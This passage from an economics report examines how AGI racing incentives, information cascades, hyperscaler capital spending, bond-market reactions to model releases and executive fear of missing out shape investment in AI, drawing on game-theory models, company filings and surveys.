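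A player who believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe under its control and a 50 percent chance under the rival's, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 10. In this example, that reduction alone covers the cost of deployment.

The weak point in Tan's argument is the assumption that the rival will accelerate regardless, which exposes the follower to the rival's risk even if it holds back. If both held back, there would be no catastrophe and each would have 0. With a prize of 100, deploying has an expected result of −10, so a player who trusted the other to hold back would hold back too. The suicide region is therefore much like the middle zone of the two-firm game, where both racing and restraint are stable. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose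 before the race begins, and restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that respond to each other. They start from an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

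In the model, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's own profits, lowers its rival's, and risks a disaster that permanently ends all profits. The risk per unit of time never falls as the technology advances, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm is rational, knows that the other is, and sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at the latest when advancing alone would not be worth the risk for a firm level with its rival. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

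Delay weakens that reassurance. If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, although outcomes in which they stop remain stable too. In one illustration, disaster comes after one period of racing on average. Racing until disaster is then stable only if a firm takes more than 15 periods, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. If the danger were greater, the delay would have to be even longer for such racing to be stable. This is the opposite of Tan's result, because here a firm that stops can end the danger by leading its rival to stop.

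Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. With their illustrative numbers and an average delay of two periods, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

- If a firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, the race always ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable.
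- Above about 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows.

These thresholds are based on invented numbers, but the pattern suggests that claims about rivals can matter as much as claims about technology. A developer who predicts that a competitor will never slow down lowers trust, whether or not the prediction is right.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help. At some moderate levels of trust, it gives each firm a reason to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, which can destroy an agreement to stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels even faster.

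*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. It models three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Faster research improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research and so raises the risk of catastrophe, which all three share. If they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance.

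The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that developers would choose that pace. The calculation therefore shows how much a common rule could slow the race if the scenario is right, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is right. In the same scenario, if a single developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. If the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

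### Copying what others seem to know

A firm may also follow its rival because the rival's investment looks like evidence that investing is wise. An information cascade is a series of decisions in which each actor copies earlier decisions instead of using its own information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of three people, whom we can imagine running companies that are considering AI.

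At the start, AI is equally likely to pay off or not for such companies. Each company runs a private trial that is right 60 percent of the time. Ann's trial goes well, so she adopts AI. Bob sees her decision but not her results. If his own trial goes well, he adopts too. If it goes badly, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts.

Carol's trial then goes badly. Her result cancels Ann's, but Bob's decision is still weak evidence that his trial went well, so she puts the chance that AI will pay off at about 53 percent and adopts it. She would also have adopted it after a good trial, so the next company learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was. A hundred companies could adopt AI because of two trials, one of which may have gone badly.

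If each trial has accuracy *a*, the chance that the companies settle on the right decision is *a*(1 + *a*) / [2(1 − *a* + *a*²)]. For *a* = 0.6 this is about 63 percent, hardly better than the 60 percent chance each company would have alone. If the companies published their trial results instead, they would eventually be almost certain of the answer.

A public prediction can make companies' decisions worse. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast before any company decides, and such forecasts are right 61 percent of the time. Because the forecast is slightly more reliable than any one company's trial, every company, including the first, follows it and ignores its own results. The group is then right 61 percent of the time, instead of 63 percent without the forecast. A much more accurate forecast would improve their decisions.

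Cascades are also fragile because so little information supports them. One public result about as reliable as a single private trial can change the next company's decision. Cascades are less likely where people can see finer differences in behaviour. For example, people can infer more about a company's private trial from its exact AI budget than from an announcement that it "uses AI".

A cascade looks the same from outside as the race in the two-firm game, but the remedies differ. Published trials could correct a mistaken cascade. If two firms already agree on the odds and fear only each other, each needs some assurance about what the other will do.

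Some organisations copy others without inferring anything about the technology. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) explain why organisations in the same field become so alike by pointing to three pressures: coercion, such as political influence; the shared standards of a profession; and imitation, which they call "mimetic". Imitation is a standard response to uncertainty. A bank that cannot tell what AI will do for it may set up an AI department mainly because respected banks have one.

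Managers can have a personal reason to do what others are doing. Scharfstein and Stein gave the best-known account in 1990. If able managers tend to receive similar information, one who acts differently from the others looks less able, and one who fails along with everyone else can blame bad luck.

Suppose a board always dismisses a manager who misses a boom that rivals caught, but dismisses only one in ten of those who joined their rivals in a failed investment. At *p* = 0.4, the manager has a 40 percent risk of dismissal if they wait while rivals invest, and a 6 percent risk if they invest too. Investing is safer for the manager whenever *p* is above about 0.09, but the firm's threshold is 0.2. So a manager might spend the firm's money on a prediction that is too doubtful to justify the investment for the firm. Chief executives who say in surveys that they fear falling behind may be worried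 about the company or about their own jobs.

### What a firm gains by waiting

The two-firm game leaves out a good reason to wait: a firm can often enter later on better terms. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes the trade-off between the profit a firm loses by delaying and the savings a longer adjustment period can bring in buying and integrating the technology. With AI, a late entrant may also get better tools, can study other companies' mistakes, and may know by then whether the prediction was true.

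Suppose a firm that waits can still buy the technology, at price *c*, after the prediction comes true. It then earns the same 50 as an early investor, but loses 45 worth of business before it buys. Waiting while the rival invests is worth *p*(50 − 45 − *c*), and investing early is better only when *p* is above 30/(45 + *c*).

| Later price | Probability above which to follow a rival that invests |
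|---|---|
| Later entry impossible | 0.2 |
| 30, the same as today | 0.4 |
| 15 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 |

Even if the price doesn't fall, the chance to enter later doubles the threshold, so a firm that puts *p* at 0.3 can wait while its rival invests. If the rival also waits, waiting is better at any probability below certainty, because both firms can buy once they know whether the prediction was right, without having lost any customers. But if a rush for chips or electrical equipment doubled the later price to 60, the threshold for a firm whose rival invests would fall to about 0.29.

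When going second has large enough benefits, firms may be reluctant to go first. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (2019) models two firms, where the first to invest gets a temporary monopoly and the second gets better information and lower costs. The firms rush to invest only when market demand is in one of two separate ranges, and otherwise tend to be reluctant to lead. Tan describes a similar result by Weeds, in which enough uncertainty leads both firms to delay. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

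Waiting has a drawback if a firm learns mainly by using the technology. A firm with no experience of AI may struggle to tell which of its rivals' mistakes to avoid, and cheaper tools will not give it staff who know how to use them.

### When coming second is not a disaster

The pressure to act on a doubtful prediction depends mainly on how much a firm loses by falling behind. In the original game, if that loss is 10 instead of 100, a firm should follow its rival only when *p* is above 0.5. If it loses nothing, it should invest only when *p* is above 0.6, whatever its rival does, so the middle zone disappears. Public predictions can then affect investment only by changing what firms believe about AI.

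The AGI models' results depend on the same assumption. Tan supposes that the follower keeps almost nothing, not even its independence. With the earlier numbers, if the follower received a quarter of the prize, the prize would have to exceed 40, rather than 20, for leading to beat following. An equal split would remove the incentive to lead. Tan therefore suggests agreements to share the winner's gains, along with financial penalties for unsafe deployment.

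Gan doesn't assume that the winner takes everything, because customers can switch to a later model. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The outcome still changes a great deal when speed matters more or less for winning:

| How much speed affects who wins | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
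|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Half as much as in the main case | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Main case | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Twice as much | 95% | 15 | 81% |

If developers published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication takes time, and companies keep some research private.

A large prize for the winner doesn't guarantee a race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show that a tiny head start can keep rivals out if they have no way to leap ahead. A prediction that one developer is about to win could then lead the others to give up. Firms can also spend heavily without fearing a particular rival. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, assumes that each improvement in a model is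 worth more than the last. Under many versions of this assumption, firms invest as much as they can borrow.

All these models treat each company as a single decision-maker that knows what it stands to gain and lose. Real companies have to estimate this, and a prediction can change their estimate. A bank that starts using AI a year late may lose a few customers, while a developer that falls a year behind might lose its investors. If the bank's managers hear only from developers, they may believe they face the same risks as a developer.

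Comparing firms with and without competitors could help separate fear of rivals from other motives. *Paying for Progress* proposes such a test for hospitals. A hospital with no local rival can still gain by learning early, but it has no reason to rush to lock in patients, since no rival could take them.

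## How predictions move investors and data-centre spending

Four American companies have invested the most in AI: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. They own many of the data centres where developers train and run models. The companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power supply) nearly tripled in two years.

| Billions of dollars, calendar years | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as planned in October |
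|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 131 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 250 | about 410 | 720–740 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are rounded from the companies' own results, and the plans for 2026 are from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Not all of the money goes to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, about a third of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud business.

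The plans have tended to grow. In January 2026 the four companies together expected to spend at least $640 billion that year. None had published a figure for 2027 by the end of October, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Goldman Sachs forecast $1.2 trillion for the five largest US cloud companies, compared with an average Wall Street forecast of $1.1 trillion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *AI giants' spending set to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, including Chinese ones, to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

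### From an expected capability to a building

Meta's AI system Muse shows how a technical expectation becomes a financial one. Muse is expensive to run, but in October 2026 Meta told investors that it expected to make the system more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once revenue had grown. Meta said Muse would be "highly profitable" if efficiency kept improving quickly for a few more years.

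A forecast that shortens the expected timeline for AI can raise share prices even if investors don't expect AI to earn more in the end. In principle, a share is worth the profits that investors expect from it, with later profits counting for less. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the same stream of profits is worth 21 percent more if it starts two years sooner.

Lenders think differently because they get no share of a spectacular profit and mainly need someone to keep paying. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the Louisiana buildings from 2029 and the Texas buildings from 2028. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80 percent of the Louisiana project. Meta's first lease there lasts only four years, but if Meta leaves and the site has lost value, it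 must compensate the owners up to a cap. The people financing the project can therefore rely largely on Meta's ability to pay, without forming their own view of when AGI will arrive.

Such contracts also make it hard for companies to cut their spending later. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. It had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Alphabet will owe most of this money even if its executives change their minds about AI.

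Until recently the four companies could pay for construction out of their profits, so only their own executives had to believe it was worthwhile. That is changing. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the last quarter of that period, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or find partners, and the more outside money it needs, the more the opinions of lenders and shareholders matter.

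### "The risk of underinvesting"

In July 2024 an analyst at Barclays asked Alphabet's executives whether cloud companies might have built too much by the following year. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He reasoned that Alphabet could use surplus equipment for its other services and that the equipment would last a long time. On the same call Ruth Porat, the departing chief financial officer, said that businesses and governments that did not focus on technological advancement "will be left behind".

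Pichai's argument depends on how much Alphabet would lose on equipment it turned out not to need, not on any date for AGI. That potential loss has probably grown, because Alphabet plans to spend nearly four times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. About 65 percent of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Surplus buildings are much safer to own than surplus chips because they last from seven to forty years.

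Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument, but with a timeline, on the *Access* podcast in September 2025, as Smith (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*. Zuckerberg said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that if superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, Meta would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

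Suppose that building quickly wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and that building slowly costs Meta *L* billion dollars if it comes early. This argument for building quickly then holds only if the probability of early arrival is above 200/(200 + *L*). That threshold is about 17 percent if *L* is 1,000 (a trillion dollars) and 50 percent if *L* is 200. Zuckerberg gave neither the probability nor *L*, and outsiders have no good way to estimate *L*.

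Companies can also have other reasons for announcing spending figures. A few weeks before the podcast, at a White House dinner, Zuckerberg told President Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone then caught him apologising: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Meta's chief financial officer later said the figure covered all the company's planned US investment, including business operations. Actual spending is therefore a safer measure of the effect of predictions than pledges are.

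Also, not all executives talk the way Zuckerberg does. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon and Alphabet, which have the two largest spending plans, never mentioned superintelligence when they presented their results in October 2026. Their executives may still have AGI in mind, but they justified the spending to shareholders mostly by citing customer demand.

### How a rival's new model lowers the value of one's own

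One reason to fear being late is that AI models lose customers very quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this with weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to almost any developer's models. The data run from February 2024 to October 2026 and include 62 models that were among the most capable on sale when released.

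The measurement starts four weeks after a model's launch, once customers have had time to try it. From that point, the typical leading model loses half of its share of revenue in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year, it has about 4 percent of its original share. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18 percent of the marketplace's revenue, then fell below 1 percent within a year of its launch.

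A trained model gives the same quality of answer a year later, and its price seldom changes, but it loses share to newer models. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the lost share to newer models from other companies and most of the rest to the developer's own newer models.

In their model of demand, the loss is so fast because customers compare the AI models on sale at that moment, and small differences in capability have large effects. An advantage of one standard deviation in measured capability multiplies a model's share by about fifteen. If every alternative improves by a tenth of a standard deviation, a model with a small share loses about 24 percent of it, because e^(−2.74 × 0.1) is about 0.76. The developer must therefore improve as fast as its rivals to keep its position.

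This result has limits, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line of code, while a large company with a negotiated contract moves more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, models used for role-play take seven months to lose half their share, and models used for translation don't lose share at all. The market has also grown so fast that a shrinking share can still bring in a steady income. Among leading models still on sale after a year, typical revenue on the platform was only 8 percent lower. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, it would have been 67 to 78 percent lower.

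A data centre doesn't lose its value when a model does, because the owner can use the same chips to run the next one. Rapid obsolescence is therefore a reason to keep training new models, but only indirectly a reason to build data centres. Training them so often may not be wasteful. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit a better model takes from rivals is about three quarters of the benefit that customers receive without paying for it, so by that measure developers invest too little. The estimate treats rivals' investment plans as fixed and doesn't include any danger from building AI too quickly.

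### Customers who are already paying

The companies explain their spending more simply, saying that customers want more computing power than they can supply. Google's cloud revenue grew by 48 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*) and by 82 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and it more than doubled in the third quarter. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose by 48 percent that quarter (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

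Capital expenditure at Alphabet and Microsoft has not grown much faster than their cloud revenue. In the third quarter, Alphabet's rose 114 percent from a year earlier, roughly in line with its cloud revenue, while Microsoft's rose about 30 percent, more slowly than Azure. When Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October, it blamed suppliers' late delivery of capacity, not a shortage of customers.

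This is strong evidence that the companies would have built a great deal without any predictions of AGI. But predictions still affect demand, because some of the customers are AI developers spending money that investors gave them in the hope of AGI. In January 2026, Microsoft reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. If OpenAI's investors stopped believing its predictions, some of that revenue could disappear.

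A data centre also has to earn money for many years after it opens, so today's customers can justify only part of the spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended its plans by predicting that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. Amazon also has something to sell, but its prediction is about sales, which analysts can check every quarter.

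Goldman Sachs estimates that the five largest companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue in the coming years to break even. That figure looks low. If two-thirds of a $1.2 trillion budget went on servers, and the servers lost value over the useful life Alphabet assumes in its accounts, they would lose about $130 billion of value each year. Buildings, electricity and staff would add to that, and breaking even on several such budgets in a row would take much more than $300 billion a year.

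### What the bond market makes of new models

Share prices can rise because investors expect a few companies to do well, so a rise is weak evidence that they expect AI to transform the economy. Government bonds provide better evidence because the US government does not sell AI, and *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses them to look for that expectation. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

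They studied bond yields, the annual returns buyers lock in by holding bonds until they mature. When demand for a bond rises, its price rises and its yield falls. Economic theory suggests that good news about transformative AI should raise yields, because people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who think AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save.

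A standard formula shows these effects:

*r* = ρ + *h* + γ*g* − ½γ²σ²

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, and *h* is the annual chance of an outcome that makes savings worthless, such as human extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs money. Expected growth in consumption is *g*, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last term covers uncertainty about growth, σ, which lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

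Long-term bond yields fell around the average AI model release, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A drop of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at maturity by about 1 percent. Most of the movement began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some people outside the companies had already tried the model.

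Because thirty dates are not many and other news moves bonds every day, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times using random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a fall as large as the real one occurring by chance was about 4 percent for the 15 trading days either side of a release. For 30 days either side, it was 13 percent, too high to be convincing. A second test, which shifted the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gave 8 and 15 percent for the same two periods.

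The result is clearer when the releases are split by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved closer or further away. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and the fall was statistically significant in both windows by the random-date test. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Removing any single release changes the result little, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

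Taken literally, the formula with γ equal to 2 implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. It is hard to believe that investors lowered their growth expectations by so much while AI was improving faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

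AI could lower yields on safe bonds even as the whole economy grows. It may enrich people who own shares while making others expect lower wages. If the people expecting lower wages mostly determine the price of safe bonds, their worries could push yields down. AI may also make wealthy people wealthier, and they would save much of the gain, some of it in government bonds.

Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more optimistic explanation. Faster growth brings the US government much more tax revenue but raises its spending only slightly. They cite official budget estimates that when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. Good news about AI would therefore make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

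They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 releases, found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. If the relationship is proportional, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points to produce that fall, which is far more believable than the change the simple formula implies.

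But if investors thought the government had become less likely to default, insurance against default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of that insurance around the releases. The explanation also holds only if Congress keeps the extra revenue, and Lustig and colleagues point out that Congress cut taxes within a few years of the late-1990s surpluses.

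The estimated effect also depends on which models a study includes. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all the releases, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open models was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones.

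Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may be responding to who will profit from AI more than to how soon it will arrive. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of AGI closer and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two studies use different samples, and neither sample is large.

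These studies suggest that at least some bond investors think AI could affect the whole economy. They are weaker evidence that developers' predictions influence investors, because investors can test a new model for themselves. They also don't show how money reaches data centres. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting response to model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to many developers.

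### A memo from 2028

An episode in February 2026 seemed to show that merely describing the future could move share prices. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini is a small firm that sells research to investors and does not develop AI. It called the memo a scenario rather than a prediction.

In the story, AI agents become so capable that companies lay off large numbers of office workers. The workers spend less, so companies earn less and cut costs by buying more AI. Agents also shop around for their users, which destroys the fees that delivery apps and card companies depend on. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its 2026 peak.

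The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1 percent, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies by about 1.7 percent. Shares in DoorDash, American Express and the investment firm Blackstone, which were all named in the memo, each fell by more than 5 percent.

Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and Trump had announced a new 15 percent global tariff over the weekend. IBM fell by about 13 percent, its worst day since 2000, but Anthropic had just announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use. So the memo was at most one cause of the fall in the wider market. The losses at DoorDash and the card companies are better evidence of its influence, since a tariff is not an obvious reason to sell shares in a food-delivery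 company.

The memo contained no new data about any of these companies. If it moved their prices, it may have done so by persuading investors of a danger they had overlooked. Or some investors may have sold only because they knew everyone else had read it too, as in the two-firm game.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It pointed out that there were about 11 percent more job advertisements for software engineers than a year earlier, and that surveys showed no sudden jump in the daily use of AI at work. It also argued that new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If companies tried to automate everything at once, it said, the price of computing power would rise until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. It added that when a technology lowers costs, prices tend to fall, so people can buy more.

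The argument about computing costs is the most useful, because those costs would slow the events in the memo even if AI became as capable as it is in the memo. The job advertisements are weaker evidence, because they reflect what employers wanted in early 2026, before the memo's crisis begins. Citadel Securities was also not neutral, since it makes its money from trading. Its argument has held up so far, but the memo's story is set in 2028 and could still come true.

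### The share falls of autumn 2026

By the autumn, investors were worrying less about what AI might do to other companies and more about what it was costing its builders. There had been a sign of this in July, when Alphabet's shares dipped after it raised its spending forecast and reported negative free cash flow, even though its revenue and profits had beaten expectations (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*).

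On Thursday 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent, erasing about $500 billion of market value, after its revenue and earnings missed expectations. Chittum describes it as the worst trading day in the company's history. Revenue from Google Search had grown by 12 percent when analysts expected 15, and some investors feared that AI was taking away its users. Amazon's shares fell by about 7 percent that evening, after it reported disappointing results and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the past year.

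But Microsoft's results had beaten expectations, and its shares had risen about 4 percent the evening before, although it planned to spend $170 billion in 2026. Investors seem to have tolerated enormous spending as long as the rest of the business was growing fast enough to support it.

An investor can expect AGI by 2030 and still sell Alphabet shares over concerns about heavy spending or the future of Google Search. Competition may pass the benefits of AI to customers, and the chips bought in 2026 may wear out before the profits arrive. Developers therefore can't necessarily stop a share price from falling by predicting faster progress. Faster progress may hurt Alphabet's shareholders if new models soon make today's obsolete and threaten Google Search.

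Amazon and Alphabet still planned to spend more in 2027 when they reported their October results. Lower share prices don't cancel a data centre already under construction, and companies with large contracts have little choice but to continue for a while. New projects are easier to stop. If lenders become as wary as shareholders, companies with negative cash flow may have to build less, even if their executives still believe underinvesting is the greater risk.

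## How fear of falling behind drives companies to adopt AI

Most companies decide which AI tools to buy, how many and how soon, rather than developing AI or building data centres themselves. Their managers probably hear many of the developers' predictions second-hand, from directors, suppliers and competitors.

Pressure to adopt AI can come from a company's own board, as when a director asks the chief executive what the company is doing about AI. Ben Elms, who runs Expereo, a company that sells network services to multinational companies, writes in *2026 Where ambition, innovation and reality collide* (2026) that boardroom pressure to "keep up" is speeding up spending, often before companies have a way to evaluate it.

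The chief executive then asks suppliers for advice, and some suppliers have made strong claims. IBM (2025), announcing a survey of chief executives, quoted its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, as writing that leaders not using AI and their own data were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". In Cisco's *CEOs Embrace AI, But Knowledge Gaps Threaten Strategic Decisions and Growth* (2025), chief product officer Jeetu Patel predicted that every company would eventually be either an AI company or "irrelevant". Neither man gave a date or a way to check his claim.

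Next, a competitor announces an AI assistant that takes orders. The wholesaler can't tell from the announcement whether the assistant works, so copying it could mean joining an information cascade. But the chief executive knows the board will more easily forgive a failed project if competitors tried the same thing.

The wholesaler tries out an assistant with ten volunteers in customer service, and they like it. Extending it to everyone is harder, because the product data sits in three old systems and many employees ignore the new tool. Such problems are common. The chief executives in IBM's survey said only 25 percent of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return, and only 16 percent had spread across the whole company. Half said the pace of recent investment had left them with disconnected technology.

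A year later, the board wants to know whether the assistant paid for itself. The company can't tell, since nobody recorded how long an order took before the assistant was introduced, and sales have risen because people are building more houses. Only about a third of companies worldwide both have measures of AI's impact and check the results of their AI training, according to Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*. A company that doesn't know whether its last AI project worked has little evidence to guide its decision about the next one, except what its competitors seem to be doing.

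### What executives say about their motives

Several surveys have asked executives about this fear. The market-research company IDC ran one for Expereo, which published the results in *AI Investment Boom Fuelled More by Fear of Missing Out* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries | The risk of falling behind drives them to invest in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value | 64% |
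| Cisco, 2026 | 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries | They fear the business is missing opportunities because of a lack of investment | 65% |
| IDC for Expereo, 2026 | 800 technology leaders in the US, Europe and Asia Pacific | They are investing aggressively in AI with little evaluation, out of fear of being left behind | 20% |

All three sponsors sell related products. IBM sells AI software and consulting, and Cisco sells the equipment that connects data centres and offices. Expereo offers to fix poor networks, which it says are largely to blame for disappointing AI projects.

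IBM asked about "some technologies", not AI alone, so a chief executive could agree because of one small purchase. The same people were more cautious about technology adoption in general. In IBM's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth*, only 37 percent said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", and 65 percent said their organisation chose uses for AI according to the expected return. Still, the 64 percent who agreed were admitting to something slightly embarrassing, which makes their answer more believable.

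Chief executives' fear of underinvesting hardly changed between Cisco's 2025 and 2026 surveys, if the most similarly worded statements are compared. CXO Insight Middle East's *New Cisco Research* (2026) reports that 65 percent worried about underinvesting in AI, up from 53 percent the year before. But the 53 percent in the 2025 survey were worried that a lack of investment in *technology* was making them lose competitive advantage. Two-thirds in that survey were also concerned about the opportunity costs of not investing more in technology, which is closer to the 2026 wording.

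Davison (2026), in *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on*, gives another version of the results, 67 percent, up from 57. These are probably the African results, since the article appeared in South Africa and includes comments from Cisco's head of African business.

Expereo's 20 percent figure is hard to interpret because the answer combines aggressive spending, little evaluation and fear, so a company that invested cautiously out of fear would not fit it. The share giving this answer also varied widely by region, at 37 percent of organisations in Asia Pacific, 13 percent in Europe and 10 percent in the US. If the global figure is a simple average of the three regions, about six in ten of the organisations that gave this answer were in Asia Pacific.

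The highest shares were in Australia (45 percent) and Vietnam (44 percent), according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Survey* (2026). Organisations in Asia Pacific were also more likely to say that AI had exceeded their expectations (40 percent, compared with 24 percent worldwide). So the survey contains no evidence that fearful investors got worse results, although managers in some countries may be more inclined to agree with survey statements.

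The description of a second number from the same survey changed as people repeated it. Expereo's press release said that around 70 percent of organisations were investing in AI because of its potential or out of fear, and that they lagged in evaluating returns. Elms wrote that 70 percent were investing "without careful evaluation or ROI analysis". Enterprise Times' *Is FOMO driving AI investment* (2026), a review of the full report, said the 70 percent were investing in AI to deliver growth, and found some of the data unclear. A manager who read only Elms's version could conclude that most competitors had stopped checking whether AI was worth the money.

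These results don't show what caused the executives' fear or what they would have done without it. A chief executive might worry because Amodei predicted that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear, because a competitor won a contract, or because customers keep asking about AI. A developer's prediction would have helped cause the decision to adopt AI only in the first case.

Fear can also hold companies back. ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* describes a survey in which 23 percent of IT leaders feared their organisation would be left behind if it didn't understand AI better, but 28 percent feared choosing the wrong tool and wasting the investment.

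### An experiment with German tax advisers

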